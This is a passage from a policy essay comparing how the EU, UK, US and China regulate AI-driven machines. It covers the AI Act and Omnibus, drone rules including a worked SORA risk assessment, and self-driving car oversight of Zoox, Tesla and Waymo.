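Ebers thinks the Commission can solve part of the problem by issuing guidelines that explain how the laws fit together and which authority leads, and by interpreting the common requirements flexibly. The Act's rules on data quality seem to apply only to systems trained on data, and human oversight must be proportionate to a system's risk and autonomy. A machine that follows fixed instructions could then be subject to lighter requirements than one that learns.

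Guidelines can't change the law, however, so Ebers also wants the EU to revise its sector laws. Under his proposal, these laws would use the same definitions as the AI Act, refer to it where the two overlap, name a lead authority and be reviewed regularly. Each industry would also have its own guidance on AI. The AI Act would stay in force, unlike under an approach that dealt with autonomy only through existing product law.

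Ebers advises other countries not to copy the Act. He argues that privacy law addresses a fairly unified problem, while AI raises a set of loosely connected ones, from self-driving vehicles to credit scoring. This resembles Easterbrook's objection to a "law of the horse". Ebers adds that the Act would make little sense without the body of EU law around it.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, supported Ebers's research, though the paper states that the views reflect his own expertise. Some of his proposals have since become law. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*. It requires the Commission to publish guidelines by August 2027 on how the high-risk requirements fit with product laws. It also lets the Commission limit particular AI Act duties where certain product laws already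 give equivalent protection.

For machinery, the EU went further than Ebers had proposed. It exempted machines from the AI Act's main requirements and told the Commission to write equivalent ones into the Machinery Regulation, a sector law. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that manufacturers should no longer need separate assessments for an AI safety component and the complete machine.

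Others doubt that the changes will achieve much. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who had criticised the AI Act for demanding too much of high-risk systems, called the Omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real" and argued that the EU mainly gave itself more time. A statement published by the Council of the EU (2026) also warned that the August 2027 deadline, a year before the rules for AI in products begin to apply, might lead to unreliable guidelines.

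### Britain's principles for existing regulators

The UK tried a looser arrangement. In a white paper of March 2023, the government set out five principles for existing regulators to apply to AI:

- safety, security and robustness
- appropriate transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress, meaning that people can challenge a harmful decision

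The government planned no new AI regulator and, at first, no new statute. It expected that it might later give regulators a legal duty to take the principles into account. An aviation regulator would interpret "safety" for drones, and a vehicle regulator would interpret it for cars. The Law Commission, a law reform body, considered drones and self-driving cars in separate projects.

The trade association techUK supported this plan. In evidence to MPs published by the UK Parliament, its representative Katherine Holden argued that regulators are well placed to find gaps because they understand the rules they already enforce and how firms in their industries use AI. She also thought there were more than 95 existing regulators, some much further ahead than others. With that many regulators, it would probably be difficult to keep their interpretations consistent.

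Parliament's reaction was more cautious. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence* (August 2023), recommended examining whether regulators needed new powers, and the government agreed to do so. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin, in *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*, thought that by the final report in May 2024 the committee saw the government's approach as unravelling. This may be too strong, because according to UKAuthority's *MPs committee sounds warning on AI governance*, the committee still thought the sectoral approach was right, but wanted the next government to be ready to legislate if any regulator's powers proved inadequate.

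No general AI law has followed. In September, Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) reported that Britain still relied on existing laws and regulators in areas such as data protection, product safety and employment. A government spokesperson warned against assuming that this would always be enough. In October, Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) described a government struggling to agree how far new rules should go and which risks they should address. In December, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that ministers would use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek international agreement before introducing domestic legislation.

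The sectoral approach has therefore lasted, but partly because successive governments have not settled on a replacement. Current doubts about it mostly concern developers of the most advanced AI, who have no single industry regulator, unlike the makers of drones and cars.

### Objections and replies

One objection is that a regulator responsible for a single industry may come to serve that industry's interests, because it needs the industry's information and often hires its former staff. Borson and Xu accept that sector regulation tends to favour people already working in the field.

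Critics of the Omnibus see a similar danger in its treatment of machinery. Ståhl and Romani (2026), writing for the European Trade Union Confederation in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, say the change followed sustained lobbying by parts of the machinery industry. But the industry lobbied the EU's general legislators, so this example doesn't show that sector agencies are unusually easy to influence.

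A single AI regulator would face pressure from technology companies instead. In *AI Act Lacks Genuine Risk-Based Approach, Reveals New Study With Concrete Fixes* (2024), the trade group CCIA promoted research by Ebers that it had supported. Private standards bodies also write many of the technical details under both kinds of law. Companies that captured a regulator would probably do less damage if that regulator covered only one industry.

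Sector laws can also leave gaps. Ståhl and Romani imagine a warehouse forklift with an AI emergency brake that fails to recognise a worker. The driver stops in time, but nobody can establish whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. They argue that the AI Act would have required safeguards against this, but the Machinery Regulation has no such AI-specific duties. The Commission has until August 2028 to add them.

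The gap looks smaller given the dates and the existing rules. The Omnibus also postponed the AI Act's own requirements for AI in products until 2 August 2028, the date by which the new machinery rules should apply. Removing machinery from the Act therefore creates no extra delay if the Commission meets its deadline. The Machinery Regulation takes effect earlier, in January 2027, and according to Ebers it already covers human oversight and records of safety-related decisions.

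Ståhl and Romani make a stronger case about the content of the new rules. Nobody yet knows exactly how the Commission will carry over each requirement. A narrower definition of "safety component" might also exclude systems such as AI-supported braking. Manufacturers can use the AI Act's technical standards in the meantime, but standards cannot create duties that the law doesn't impose.

Other machines may not fit any sector. A delivery robot that travels along the pavement is neither an aircraft nor quite a car. Tort law would still apply, as Borson and Xu point out, but it mostly works after someone has been hurt. Governments that choose sector rules therefore need a way to assign new machines to a regulator before those machines become common.

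Another objection to separate rules is that people may receive different protection depending on which machine harms them. Some differences are justified, since a forklift, a car and a drone pose different physical dangers. Differences are harder to justify for privacy or discrimination, where the harm may be the same whatever the machine. Safety agencies may also not regard these problems as their job, as the FAA's early approach to drone privacy showed.

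Risk-based rules may not solve this. *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking* argues that the AI Act protects human rights less effectively because it moved away from the rights-based approach of EU data protection law. Ebers agrees that product safety law is poorly suited to protecting rights, and explains that the EU relied on it because the EU's powers over fundamental rights are limited. Lawmakers could reasonably combine sector rules on physical safety with general laws on privacy and discrimination, as the EU and the UK already do to some extent.

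Finally, sector agencies can be slow, but a cross-sector law can be delayed just as easily. By 2022 the US Department of Transportation had adapted its occupant-protection standards for driverless cars without manual controls, but it had no binding standard for the automated driving itself. In the EU, the Commission had asked European standards bodies to finish the AI Act's technical standards by April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline, many national authorities were not ready, and the EU postponed the high-risk requirements due to apply from August 2026. An aviation agency can at least revise its drone guidance without waiting for standards that suit every other industry.

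Sector regulators can only respond to AI if they have enough qualified staff. The British government promised its regulators £10 million to help them do so. In May 2024 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called this "clearly insufficient", particularly when compared with the UK revenues of the leading AI developers.

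## Drone rules in the United States, Europe and China

Drones show how well an established regulator copes with a machine its rules weren't written for. The United States, the European Union and China all regulate drones under aviation law, but they use different criteria to decide which flights need permission. The EU looks mainly at the danger a flight poses, and China looks mainly at the drone's weight and where it flies. The United States has so far looked mainly at whether the pilot can see the drone.

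### American drone law before 2016

The federal government has exclusive sovereignty over American airspace, so the FAA decides who may fly and how. States and cities keep some powers on the ground. In 2013, for example, Virginia imposed a two-year moratorium on police using drones to gather evidence, as Ravich (2018) recounts in *Grounding Innovation*. But in 2017 a federal court struck down restrictions that the city of Newton, Massachusetts, had placed on low flights over private land.

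Landowners also have some claim to low airspace, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1946 that they own the air immediately above their land (Kovac, 2024, *Tragedy of the Commons, Civil Drones and Hybrid Modes of Technology Regulation*). The court left the upper limit somewhere between 83 feet, the height of the flights in that case, and 500 feet, where public airspace began. Small drones mostly fly between those heights.

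The FAA also had to establish that a drone was an aircraft. In October 2011 Raphael Pirker flew a model glider around the University of Virginia. The FAA fined him $10,000 for reckless flying, alleging that the glider had passed under a crane and through a tunnel with moving traffic. In 2014 a judge threw out the fine because the agency had never made an enforceable rule for model aircraft. The judge wrote that, on the FAA's reading, its regulations could cover even someone flying a paper plane. The National Transportation Safety Board, which hears appeals, reversed the decision that November because the statute covers any contrivance designed to fly and makes no exception for unmanned ones. Pirker later settled for $1,100 without admitting wrongdoing.

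The statute's technology-neutral definition gave the FAA authority over drones without a new law. But the definition didn't tell drone pilots what they had to do, and the only rule the FAA could enforce against Pirker was a general ban on careless or reckless flying. Koops and Bennett Moses warned that very general rules have this weakness.

Congress's 2012 mandate gave the FAA until 30 September 2015 to integrate drones into the airspace, with a final rule for small drones due in August 2014. The agency didn't propose that rule until February 2015 or finish it until 2016. In the meantime, companies had three main ways to fly legally:

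- They could work with a public body, such as a state university, that held an FAA certificate. The agency issued 423 of these in 2013.
- They could apply for an experimental certificate, which the FAA rarely granted and which didn't allow them to carry goods for payment.
- They could ask for an exemption under Section 333 of the 2012 law. The FAA granted thousands of these case by case. In 2015 it began giving exemption holders a standard permission to fly small drones by day below 200 feet.

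Ravich argues that these restrictions were excessive and that regulators based them on fear, not data. He thinks commercial drones should be treated as a "permissionless innovation", meaning that people could fly unless regulators showed a good reason to stop them, and the authorities would deal with reckless pilots afterwards. In his view, the permits mainly burdened operators who were already careful, while unscrupulous ones flew anyway. Critics also questioned the evidence for the ban, since reported encounters between drones and aircraft took place above 3,000 feet, far higher than commercial drones were meant to fly. The reports may have been unreliable, or some drone pilots may have been ignoring the limits.

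Ravich had been general counsel of the drone company PrecisionHawk, so he knew the permit system from the applicant's side. He argues convincingly that permit delays kept careful firms on the ground for years. He is less convincing about punishing bad pilots afterwards, because a regulator has to find reckless pilots to deter them, and some of his own evidence suggests that the FAA couldn't. The agency had issued just under two dozen fines since the Pirker case. One airport manager told him that three FAA staff covered an area the size of West Virginia. In 2016 the Department of Transportation's Inspector General found that the agency knew little about where exempted drones flew.

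Kovac argues on economic grounds that the threat of being sued won't make the people responsible for an automated drone careful enough if they can't pay for the damage it does. Kovac therefore regards efficient safety rules, set in advance, as a central part of the solution.

### Part 107 and its waivers

The 2016 rule, known as Part 107, set standard requirements for flying drones under 55 pounds (25 kg). The pilot must be at least 16 and hold a remote pilot certificate, or be under the direct supervision of someone who does. Getting the certificate requires passing a knowledge test but not a flying test. The drone must stay within sight and normally below 400 feet (about 120 metres). The original rule also banned flights at night and over people, but the FAA relaxed both bans in 2021. By January 2026 the agency had registered more than 480,000 remote pilots, according to FLYING Magazine's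 *FAA Seeks More Feedback on Consequential Drone Rule* (2026).

An operator who wants to fly outside one of these limits can apply for a waiver by showing that the flight would still be safe. Ravich reports that the FAA had issued 1,208 waivers by late November 2017. About 70% allowed night flights and 17% allowed flights beyond visual line of sight, and some waivers covered more than one limit. The head of AT&T's drone programme preferred to keep its drones within the ordinary limits to avoid constant negotiation over waivers.

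Demand for flights beyond the pilot's sight then grew quickly. Approvals rose from 1,229 in 2020 to 26,870 in 2023, according to an Inspector General's report described in McNabb's *FAA Makes Significant BVLOS Progress, But Critical Gaps Remain* (2025). These figures count permissions rather than flights, but they show how much work the FAA took on by approving flights individually. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, also found that the FAA had published general advice on waivers but had not clearly explained to applicants how it reviewed their requests or which of its offices were involved.

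The FAA started the BEYOND programme in October 2020 to move from waivers to standing rules. It has since begun a second phase, which will examine flights at airports, in controlled airspace and across borders (Daleo, 2026, *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration*).

### The proposed Part 108

In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a rule for routine drone flights beyond visual line of sight. The organisation running the drones would hold the permission and be responsible for safety, whereas Part 107 places most of the responsibility on the individual pilot.

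Lower-risk operators would need a permit, which would last two years and cover one of eight purposes, such as delivery, farming or surveying (DroneXL, 2025). Each purpose has its own limits. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive UAS BVLOS regulatory framework* (2025) lists a maximum of 55 pounds and 100 active aircraft for package delivery, and 110 pounds and 25 aircraft for aerial surveying. Both kinds of permit would allow flights over areas up to the third of five population density levels. This level includes suburbs, and the FAA expects most deliveries under permits to take place in housing developments, according to Supply Chain Dive.

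Operators that exceeded these limits would need a certificate, a more thorough FAA review of their plans and a formal system for managing safety. Both groups would need the agency's approval for each area in which they wanted to fly. According to the FAA, drone delivery companies continue to operate under Part 135, the rules for small air carriers, until the new rule is final and the agency has completed some preparatory steps.

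Under Part 108, manufacturers would test their drones against industry standards accepted by the FAA and submit a declaration of compliance instead of obtaining a traditional airworthiness certificate. They would also set limits on speed, weather and range that operators would have to follow, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The FAA already accepts such declarations for some small drones, but Part 108 would extend the approach to aircraft weighing up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kg). This would bring the rules for these drones closer to American car law, under which manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

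The proposal would use three measures to keep aircraft apart. Companies called automated data service providers would help drones avoid one another and crewed aircraft. These companies would need FAA approval under a companion rule, Part 146. Drones would also carry equipment to detect and avoid other aircraft that broadcast their position. Finally, the FAA would change the right-of-way rules, which has been the most controversial part of the proposal.

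Small drones currently give way to all other aircraft. Under the proposal, a drone flying under Part 108 would have priority over a crewed aircraft that wasn't broadcasting its position through the ADS-B Out radio system or an approved alternative. According to the FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), such aircraft would still have priority in the busiest controlled airspace, over the most densely populated areas, and when taking off or landing at an airport or heliport.

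More than half of the roughly 3,100 public comments discussed this change. Pilots' groups objected that Part 108 drones would not be allowed to transmit ADS-B Out. DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025) summarises their fear of a "one-way visibility gap", in which a helicopter or crop-spraying pilot couldn't detect a drone that relied on the pilot to give way. The FAA had considered making crewed aircraft carry ADS-B Out below 500 feet, but worried about the cost. In January 2026 it asked for more comments on the alternatives. Some drone companies wanted rules that set a level of performance without requiring a particular technology. Such rules would be neutral between rival products, but would still need a standard precise enough for a drone's software to recognise every device.

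Drone operators also complained that existing waiver holders had no clear way to move to the new system, and that the FAA would stop issuing new Part 107 waivers for flights out of sight. Small firms and public safety agencies feared the cost of the new organisational requirements, and many public agencies also worried about limits on foreign-made drones. Some operators said that approving every area separately would in effect recreate the waiver system. Others objected to using population density as the main measure of risk, because a fenced mine near a city may be safe to fly over.

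The rule is also late. Congress gave the FAA until September 2024 to propose it and 16 months after publication to finish it. The FAA published the proposal on 7 August 2025, which made 7 December 2026 the final deadline. The FAA also missed an earlier White House date for the final rule, February or April 2026 depending on the account. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 3 December that the final rule had been under White House review since 10 July. The FAA had still not published it by then.

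DroneXL (2026) attributes the delay to the dispute over right of way, not to bureaucratic drift. Technical work is also unfinished. GAO recommended that the FAA set clear roles and milestones to ensure that drones can communicate with, detect and avoid other aircraft, and the Department of Transportation agreed.

### Europe's three categories

The EU's drone regulation requires no prior permission for flights in its "open" category, which covers drones under 25 kg that stay within the pilot's sight and within 120 metres of the ground. They may not fly over crowds, drop objects or carry dangerous goods. Most operators must register. The permitted distance from people depends on the drone's weight and design, and manufacturers put class labels on new drones to show which rules apply.

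Flights outside these limits usually fall into the "specific" category. Some match a standard scenario, such as a short flight out of the pilot's sight over a controlled area of sparsely populated land, and the operator only has to declare that it will follow the conditions. Most others require an operational authorisation. Experienced organisations can earn a certificate that lets them approve some of their own flights.

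The "certified" category is for flights, such as those carrying passengers, with risks closer to those of conventional aviation. The remote pilot may need a licence. Britain kept the same three categories after leaving the EU.

The EU takes a different approach to crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position. Since 2023, member states have been able to designate "U-space", airspace in which drones must use digital traffic services. Crewed aircraft must make themselves electronically visible to enter U-space that air traffic controllers don't manage. This puts some of the burden on crewed aviation, but only in the areas that governments designate.

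### A worked SORA assessment

Most applicants for an operational authorisation use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), developed by the Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems, an international group of aviation regulators. The figures below are from version 2.5, published in 2024, which EASA has since adopted for the EU.

Suppose a company wants to inspect a rural power line with a drone that measures 1.5 metres across and has a top speed of 30 metres per second. The drone will fly 100 metres above the ground and well out of the pilot's sight. No more than 40 people per square kilometre live in the area below.

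The company first describes the flight, the drone, the crew and the boundaries of the operation. It then finds the basic ground risk from the drone's size and speed and the number of people below. The main part of the table is:

| People per km² | Up to 1 m and 25 m/s | Up to 3 m and 35 m/s | Up to 8 m and 75 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled ground area | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Under 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Under 50 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
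| Under 500 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Under 5,000 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Under 50,000 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

The inspection flight scores 4. Above five people per square kilometre, a tenfold increase in population density adds one point.

In the third step, the company can lower the score by reducing the danger. If it fits a parachute and provides evidence that this makes an impact much less harmful, the score falls from 4 to 3. Keeping people away from the area or showing that most of them are indoors can also lower the score.

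The next three steps deal with collisions in the air. SORA has four air risk classes, from "a", where other aircraft are very unlikely, to "d", where they are common. Uncontrolled airspace below 500 feet over countryside is normally class b. If the company accepts this class instead of arguing for a lower one, it must be able to detect about half of the aircraft nearby and avoid them.

The seventh step combines the two risks into a level from I to VI, known as the SAIL (specific assurance and integrity level):

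| Final ground risk | Air risk a | Air risk b | Air risk c | Air risk d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or less | I | II | IV | VI |
| 3 | II | II | IV | VI |
| 4 | III | III | IV | VI |
| 5 | IV | IV | IV | VI |
| 6 | V | V | V | VI |
| 7 | VI | VI | VI | VI |

The inspection flight is at level II, but would be at level III without the parachute. If the ground risk stays above 7, the operation belongs in the certified category.

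The company then considers what would happen if the drone escaped from its planned area. It looks at the land the drone could reach in three minutes at top speed, which here is 5.4 kilometres in any direction. The more people live or gather there, the more reliable the means of containing the drone must be.

In the ninth step, the company shows that it meets up to 17 safety objectives in areas such as maintenance, crew training and emergency procedures. For the least demanding version of an objective, the company's own declaration is usually enough. Stricter versions require supporting evidence, and the strictest also require checks by an independent party. Finally, the company puts everything into a safety portfolio and sends it to the national authority.

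If the same drone flew over a town with 3,000 people per square kilometre, its basic ground risk would be 6 and its air risk would normally be class c. The parachute would reduce the ground risk to 5, putting the flight at level IV. Further protection for people on the ground wouldn't lower this level, because every class c flight is at level IV or above. To lower it, the company would have to find emptier airspace or prove that other aircraft rarely used that part of the sky.

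SORA addresses one of the complaints about Part 108 by giving operators credit for parachutes and for keeping people away. But each applicant has to make its own case, which a national authority then has to assess. The permit limits in Part 108 are cruder but easier to check. Europe has tried to save time by publishing ready-made assessments for common flights, and these assessments are closer in form to the American permits.

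### China's weight classes and airspace

China's main drone law is a regulation issued by the State Council and the Central Military Commission, in force since January 2024. It divides drones into five classes: micro, light, small, medium and large. Micro drones weigh less than 250 grams empty and have low limits on speed and height. Light drones can weigh up to 7 kg at take-off, small ones up to 25 kg and medium ones up to 150 kg.

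Medium and large drones need airworthiness certification. The three smaller classes don't, but they must meet national safety standards. Pilots of small, medium and large drones need a licence. All owners must register their drones under their real names.

Airspace is the other main criterion. Micro, light and small drones can generally fly without permission in airspace designated as suitable for them, below 120 metres and away from places such as airports, borders and military sites. Elsewhere, the operator must apply to the air traffic authority by noon on the day before the flight and should receive an answer by nine that evening. Some activities need approval even in suitable airspace, including flying over crowds, dropping most kinds of objects and controlling a drone from a moving vehicle. Unlike the American proposal, the Chinese rules require drones to give way to crewed aircraft.

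China has since tightened control over individual drones. Mandatory standards that took effect in May 2026 cover real-name activation and in-flight identification. A revised Civil Aviation Law with new provisions on unmanned aircraft followed in July 2026.

The Chinese drone market is very large. The Civil Aviation Administration of China counted about 1.27 million registered drones at the end of 2023 and about 2.2 million a year later. Kovac reports 375,226 commercial and 400,858 recreational drones registered in the United States in February 2024. The comparison is approximate because the two countries register drones somewhat differently.

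### ICAO's standards

ICAO has written standards for large remotely piloted aircraft that cross borders and fly among airliners. The main operating standards were due to apply from 26 November 2026. They require an airworthiness certificate for the aircraft, a separate certificate for the operator, and a licensed remote pilot in charge of the flight. Member states can notify ICAO where their national law differs. The standards will have little effect on the inspection drone above or on most deliveries, because ICAO leaves small domestic flights to national governments.

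### Flights in which nobody can intervene

Part 107 requires a remote pilot who can take direct control. The proposed Part 108 would weaken this requirement. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* describes flight coordinators who would oversee certificated operators' aircraft and intervene if necessary, without needing a pilot's certificate. But according to DroneXL's 2025 account, an operator would need a coordinator only if the manufacturer's instructions called for one. If the FAA accepted a design whose instructions didn't, a drone could fly without anyone watching it.

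Under the FAA's proposal, even when a flight had a coordinator, that person could give only simple commands, such as a change of height or direction, and could not use a joystick or other manual controls. Many operators objected that this would remove a safeguard that skilled pilots provide today. The agency reasoned that drone safety already depends more on technology than on human intervention. This may be true of the most automated drones, but it is a weaker reason to ground operators who have flown safely by hand.

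The EU allows autonomous drones in the specific and certified categories but not in the open category, because EASA considers the checks there not thorough enough. The operator must make somebody responsible for the duties that a remote pilot would normally have.

Chinese operators must monitor their drone's flight in real time and, on flights that need approval, stay in contact with air traffic control and obey its instructions. These rules assume a human supervisor, but not necessarily a pilot. In 2023 China certified the design of the EHang EH216-S, a two-seat passenger aircraft with no pilot on board, and in March 2025 it certified the first two companies to operate it commercially. The aircraft flies itself along a set route while staff on the ground monitor it.

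ICAO's new standards assume that a remote pilot is in charge throughout the flight. The treaty that created ICAO also requires special permission before an aircraft without a pilot can fly over another country.

A failed radio link also leaves nobody able to intervene, so regulators require a plan in advance. Under Part 108, operators would need procedures for lost communications before the FAA approved an area. A SORA applicant must explain what the drone will do if the link fails, such as return to its starting point or land at a chosen site.

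## Self-driving car rules in the United States, Europe and China

In the United States, a company can run thousands of driverless taxis without the federal government first checking how well they drive, provided the cars keep their pedals and mirrors. In the European Union, an approval authority examines the driving system before the maker can sell it. China lets selected companies use automated vehicles in selected places and expands that permission in stages.

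In the United States, Europe and China, one set of authorities regulates self-driving cars and another regulates their use on the road. Aviation authorities usually regulate both drones and their use.

### Why a missing brake pedal matters

NHTSA regulates new cars through the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover features such as brakes, lights, mirrors and crash protection. According to the Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption* (2026), companies generally may not make or sell a vehicle that fails any applicable standard. Manufacturers certify compliance themselves.

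The standards contain almost nothing about driving because their drafters assumed that a state-licensed person would do it. Two driverless cars can therefore get very different treatment. Waymo, the Alphabet company that leads the American robotaxi market, adds sensors and computers to ordinary production cars but keeps the steering wheel, pedals and mirrors, so the cars still meet every standard they met before. No standard covers the driving software, so adding it doesn't violate any.

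Zoox, which Amazon owns, designed its robotaxi never to have a driver. Federal brake standard No. 135 requires a foot control for the main brakes, so a car without a pedal fails however quickly it stops. Zoox therefore needed a federal approval that Waymo's current fleet does not, as Transport Topics' *Amazon's Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis* notes. This difference doesn't depend on which car drives better. Waymo couldn't simply remove the pedals later, because federal law forbids companies from disabling required safety equipment.

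### The Zoox exemption

Zoox first tried to do without an exemption, certifying its vehicle in June 2022. NHTSA opened an investigation that year because published material suggested the car might not comply. An inspection found several failures, according to InsideEVs. Zoox told the agency that it had certified the car in good faith under a reasonable reading of the standards, but it acknowledged NHTSA's position that some hand and foot controls, wipers and mirrors were compulsory even in a car driven only by software. In 2025 NHTSA closed the investigation and let Zoox use the vehicles for demonstrations, but not for a paid service.

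Zoox applied for a commercial exemption in August 2025. The law offers four grounds for an exemption, and the maker must also show that it would serve the public interest. Zoox relied on the ground that the standards prevented it from selling a car at least as safe overall as one that complied. NHTSA granted the exemption in July 2026. Claims Journal's *Amazon's Zoox Wins First US Approval for Paid Robotaxis Without Human Controls* (2026) reported this as a national first. The exemption covers parts of eight standards, including those on wipers, lamps, rear visibility, brakes and crash protection. It lasts until 31 July 2028 and allows up to 2,500 vehicles a year. Zoox had a demonstration fleet of 105.

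NHTSA's safety finding has a narrow scope. The agency wrote that no performance requirements exist for software that replaces a human driver, and that it could not demand a higher level of safety when ruling on an exemption. According to Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026), the agency does examine, for example, whether the vehicle stops in the same distance as a car with a pedal. That comparison does not test whether the software detects when it should stop.

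NHTSA still attached conditions that affect the driving. According to NHTSA's (2026) official summary of the decision, the agency will issue Zoox "Operational Authorizations", which it may expand as the technology matures. This is closer to European drone law, in which an authority approves a particular kind of operation, than to the rest of American car regulation. The law firm Baker Donelson adds that NHTSA wanted the reporting conditions to supply data for a future national standard. But a company that keeps the pedals in its cars avoids this oversight, even if its software is worse.

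### The brake-pedal proposal

Exemptions are temporary, so NHTSA is also rewriting the standards. On 26 June 2026 it proposed to require a brake pedal only in vehicles with manual driving controls. Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) sets out the details:

- In a car without manual controls, a component such as an actuator would turn an electronic command from the driving software into braking force.
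- The car would have to stop in the same distance as before. The measurement would start when the software sent the command, instead of when a foot pressed the pedal.
- Systems on board would have to control the brakes, so a maker couldn't rely on braking signals that came only from outside the vehicle.
- Passengers in every seat would have to be able to see the brake warning light, because there would be no driver to see it.
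- The parking brake would still have to hold the car for five minutes on a 20% slope.

Adding a pedal to a self-driving car designed without manual controls might be dangerous, because a passenger could press it by accident. Self-driving cars that keep manual controls would still have to meet all the existing requirements.

The vehicle suppliers' trade group MEMA (2026) had asked for this kind of change in the name of "technology-neutral regulation". Bennett Moses also prefers rules that set a stopping distance to rules that require a particular component. But the revised standard would have to treat cars with and without controls differently to hold both to the same stopping distance. Its aim would be technology-neutral but its requirements would be technology-specific, much like the cookie rule in the EU's 2009 directive.

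By September 2026, NHTSA had begun work on eight such changes within a year, according to Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026). NHTSA suggests in *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* that individual exemptions may become unnecessary once it finishes them. None of these changes would add a test of how well a car drives.

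### Tesla's Cybercab

On 3 September 2026, Tesla began offering rides in Austin, Texas, in the Cybercab, a two-seat car with no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla had certified that the car met every applicable standard, without waiting for the new brake standard or asking for an exemption. NHTSA opened an investigation the same day, and its *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) estimates that the investigation covers 1,000 vehicles. The agency wants to know how far Tesla relied on deciding that some standards did not apply to the car.

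A week later NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests for information, according to Carscoops' *NHTSA Wants Tesla To Explain What Made Cybercab Street Legal* (2026). The agency asked whether a person could drive the car with temporary controls, and whether Tesla had used such controls to certify it. If so, Tesla had to explain why removing them afterwards did not break the ban on disabling safety equipment. NHTSA also asked for any evidence that the car failed a standard, including tests Tesla considered invalid. The company had until 30 September to reply, with a sworn statement from a responsible officer.

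Tesla's choice resembles Zoox's in 2022. If its certification holds up under the investigation, Tesla would avoid the 2,500-vehicle limit and the conditions that Zoox accepted. Rob Grant, a former executive at several self-driving companies, told Axios that the Zoox decision would help Tesla because it established that driving performance is not central to meeting the standards. That reasoning helps with questions about Tesla's camera-only driving system, but not with the missing pedal. NHTSA has reminded Tesla that a maker cannot certify a car under the existing brake rule without a foot-operated brake, so Tesla's position looks weak until the rule changes.

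The episode also shows the main drawback of self-certification. Passengers were already riding in the Cybercab when the regulator began to ask how the car complied.

### Recalls, crash reports and a planned driving standard

NHTSA can order a recall of dangerous driving software that is already on the road, and the remedy is often a software update. A standing order also requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving. The Trump administration kept the order in April 2025 but set out to streamline the reports, according to Transportation Today's *NHTSA unveils automated vehicle framework*.

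Several problems came to light in 2026. Waymo recalled thousands of cars and suspended freeway trips after some drove through construction zones at speed, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Waymo's cars had also repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. Zoox recalled its software because of how it handled heavy smoke.

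In a July letter, NHTSA told developers that it had found a clear pattern of driverless cars interfering with police and other emergency workers. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and failed to respond to flares and traffic cones. The lawyer Kara Fischer (2026) notes in *Green Lights and Red Flags* that the agency named no company and set no performance standard, but warned that it would use its enforcement powers against developers who did nothing.

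Tesla faced several investigations. ABC News' *Feds open probe into Musk's steering-wheel-free taxis* (2026) describes an investigation into crashes in fog, sun glare and other poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian. Another concerned dozens of cases in which Tesla's partial self-driving software drove cars through red lights or into the wrong lanes. NHTSA was also examining why Tesla had apparently failed to report crashes promptly. In October the agency began assessing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists three video links in support and no crashes.

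Recalls depend on someone noticing that a car has done something wrong. NHTSA therefore plans its first standard for how self-driving cars drive, listed in the federal regulatory agenda as RIN 2127-AM99. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wants to identify "behavioral competencies" and design tests to measure them. Federal law requires vehicle safety standards to be objective, and Morrison said a manufacturer must be able to know "with certainty" whether its vehicle passes. This rules out a general duty to drive carefully, though one would be easy to write. NHTSA could test whether a car stops for a school bus, but that is only one of the many situations a driver has to handle.

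The standard is still at an early stage. NHTSA is preparing an advance notice, which asks for comments before the agency drafts a proposal. Morrison aims to finish the standard before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. But the three-year, $5 million research partnership that NHTSA is funding to gather the data was announced only in July 2026. It would run until about the middle of 2029, so the rule may have to rely on partial results.

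NHTSA had earlier proposed a voluntary programme called AV STEP, in January 2025. Companies would have reported on their vehicles and made some information public in exchange for possible exemptions. Carmakers objected to the paperwork, while the National Safety Council wanted the programme to be compulsory. The agency withdrew it in June 2026 because it expected few companies to join. Companies that can already deploy converted cars without voluntary oversight are unlikely to sign up for it.

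### State permits and Congress

States have different rules for permitting self-driving cars. California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and commercial use. The state's Public Utilities Commission then decides whether the company can charge passengers. Texas, where Tesla launched the Cybercab, has been more permissive, but in 2025 it passed a law requiring companies to get state authorisation for commercial driverless vehicles.

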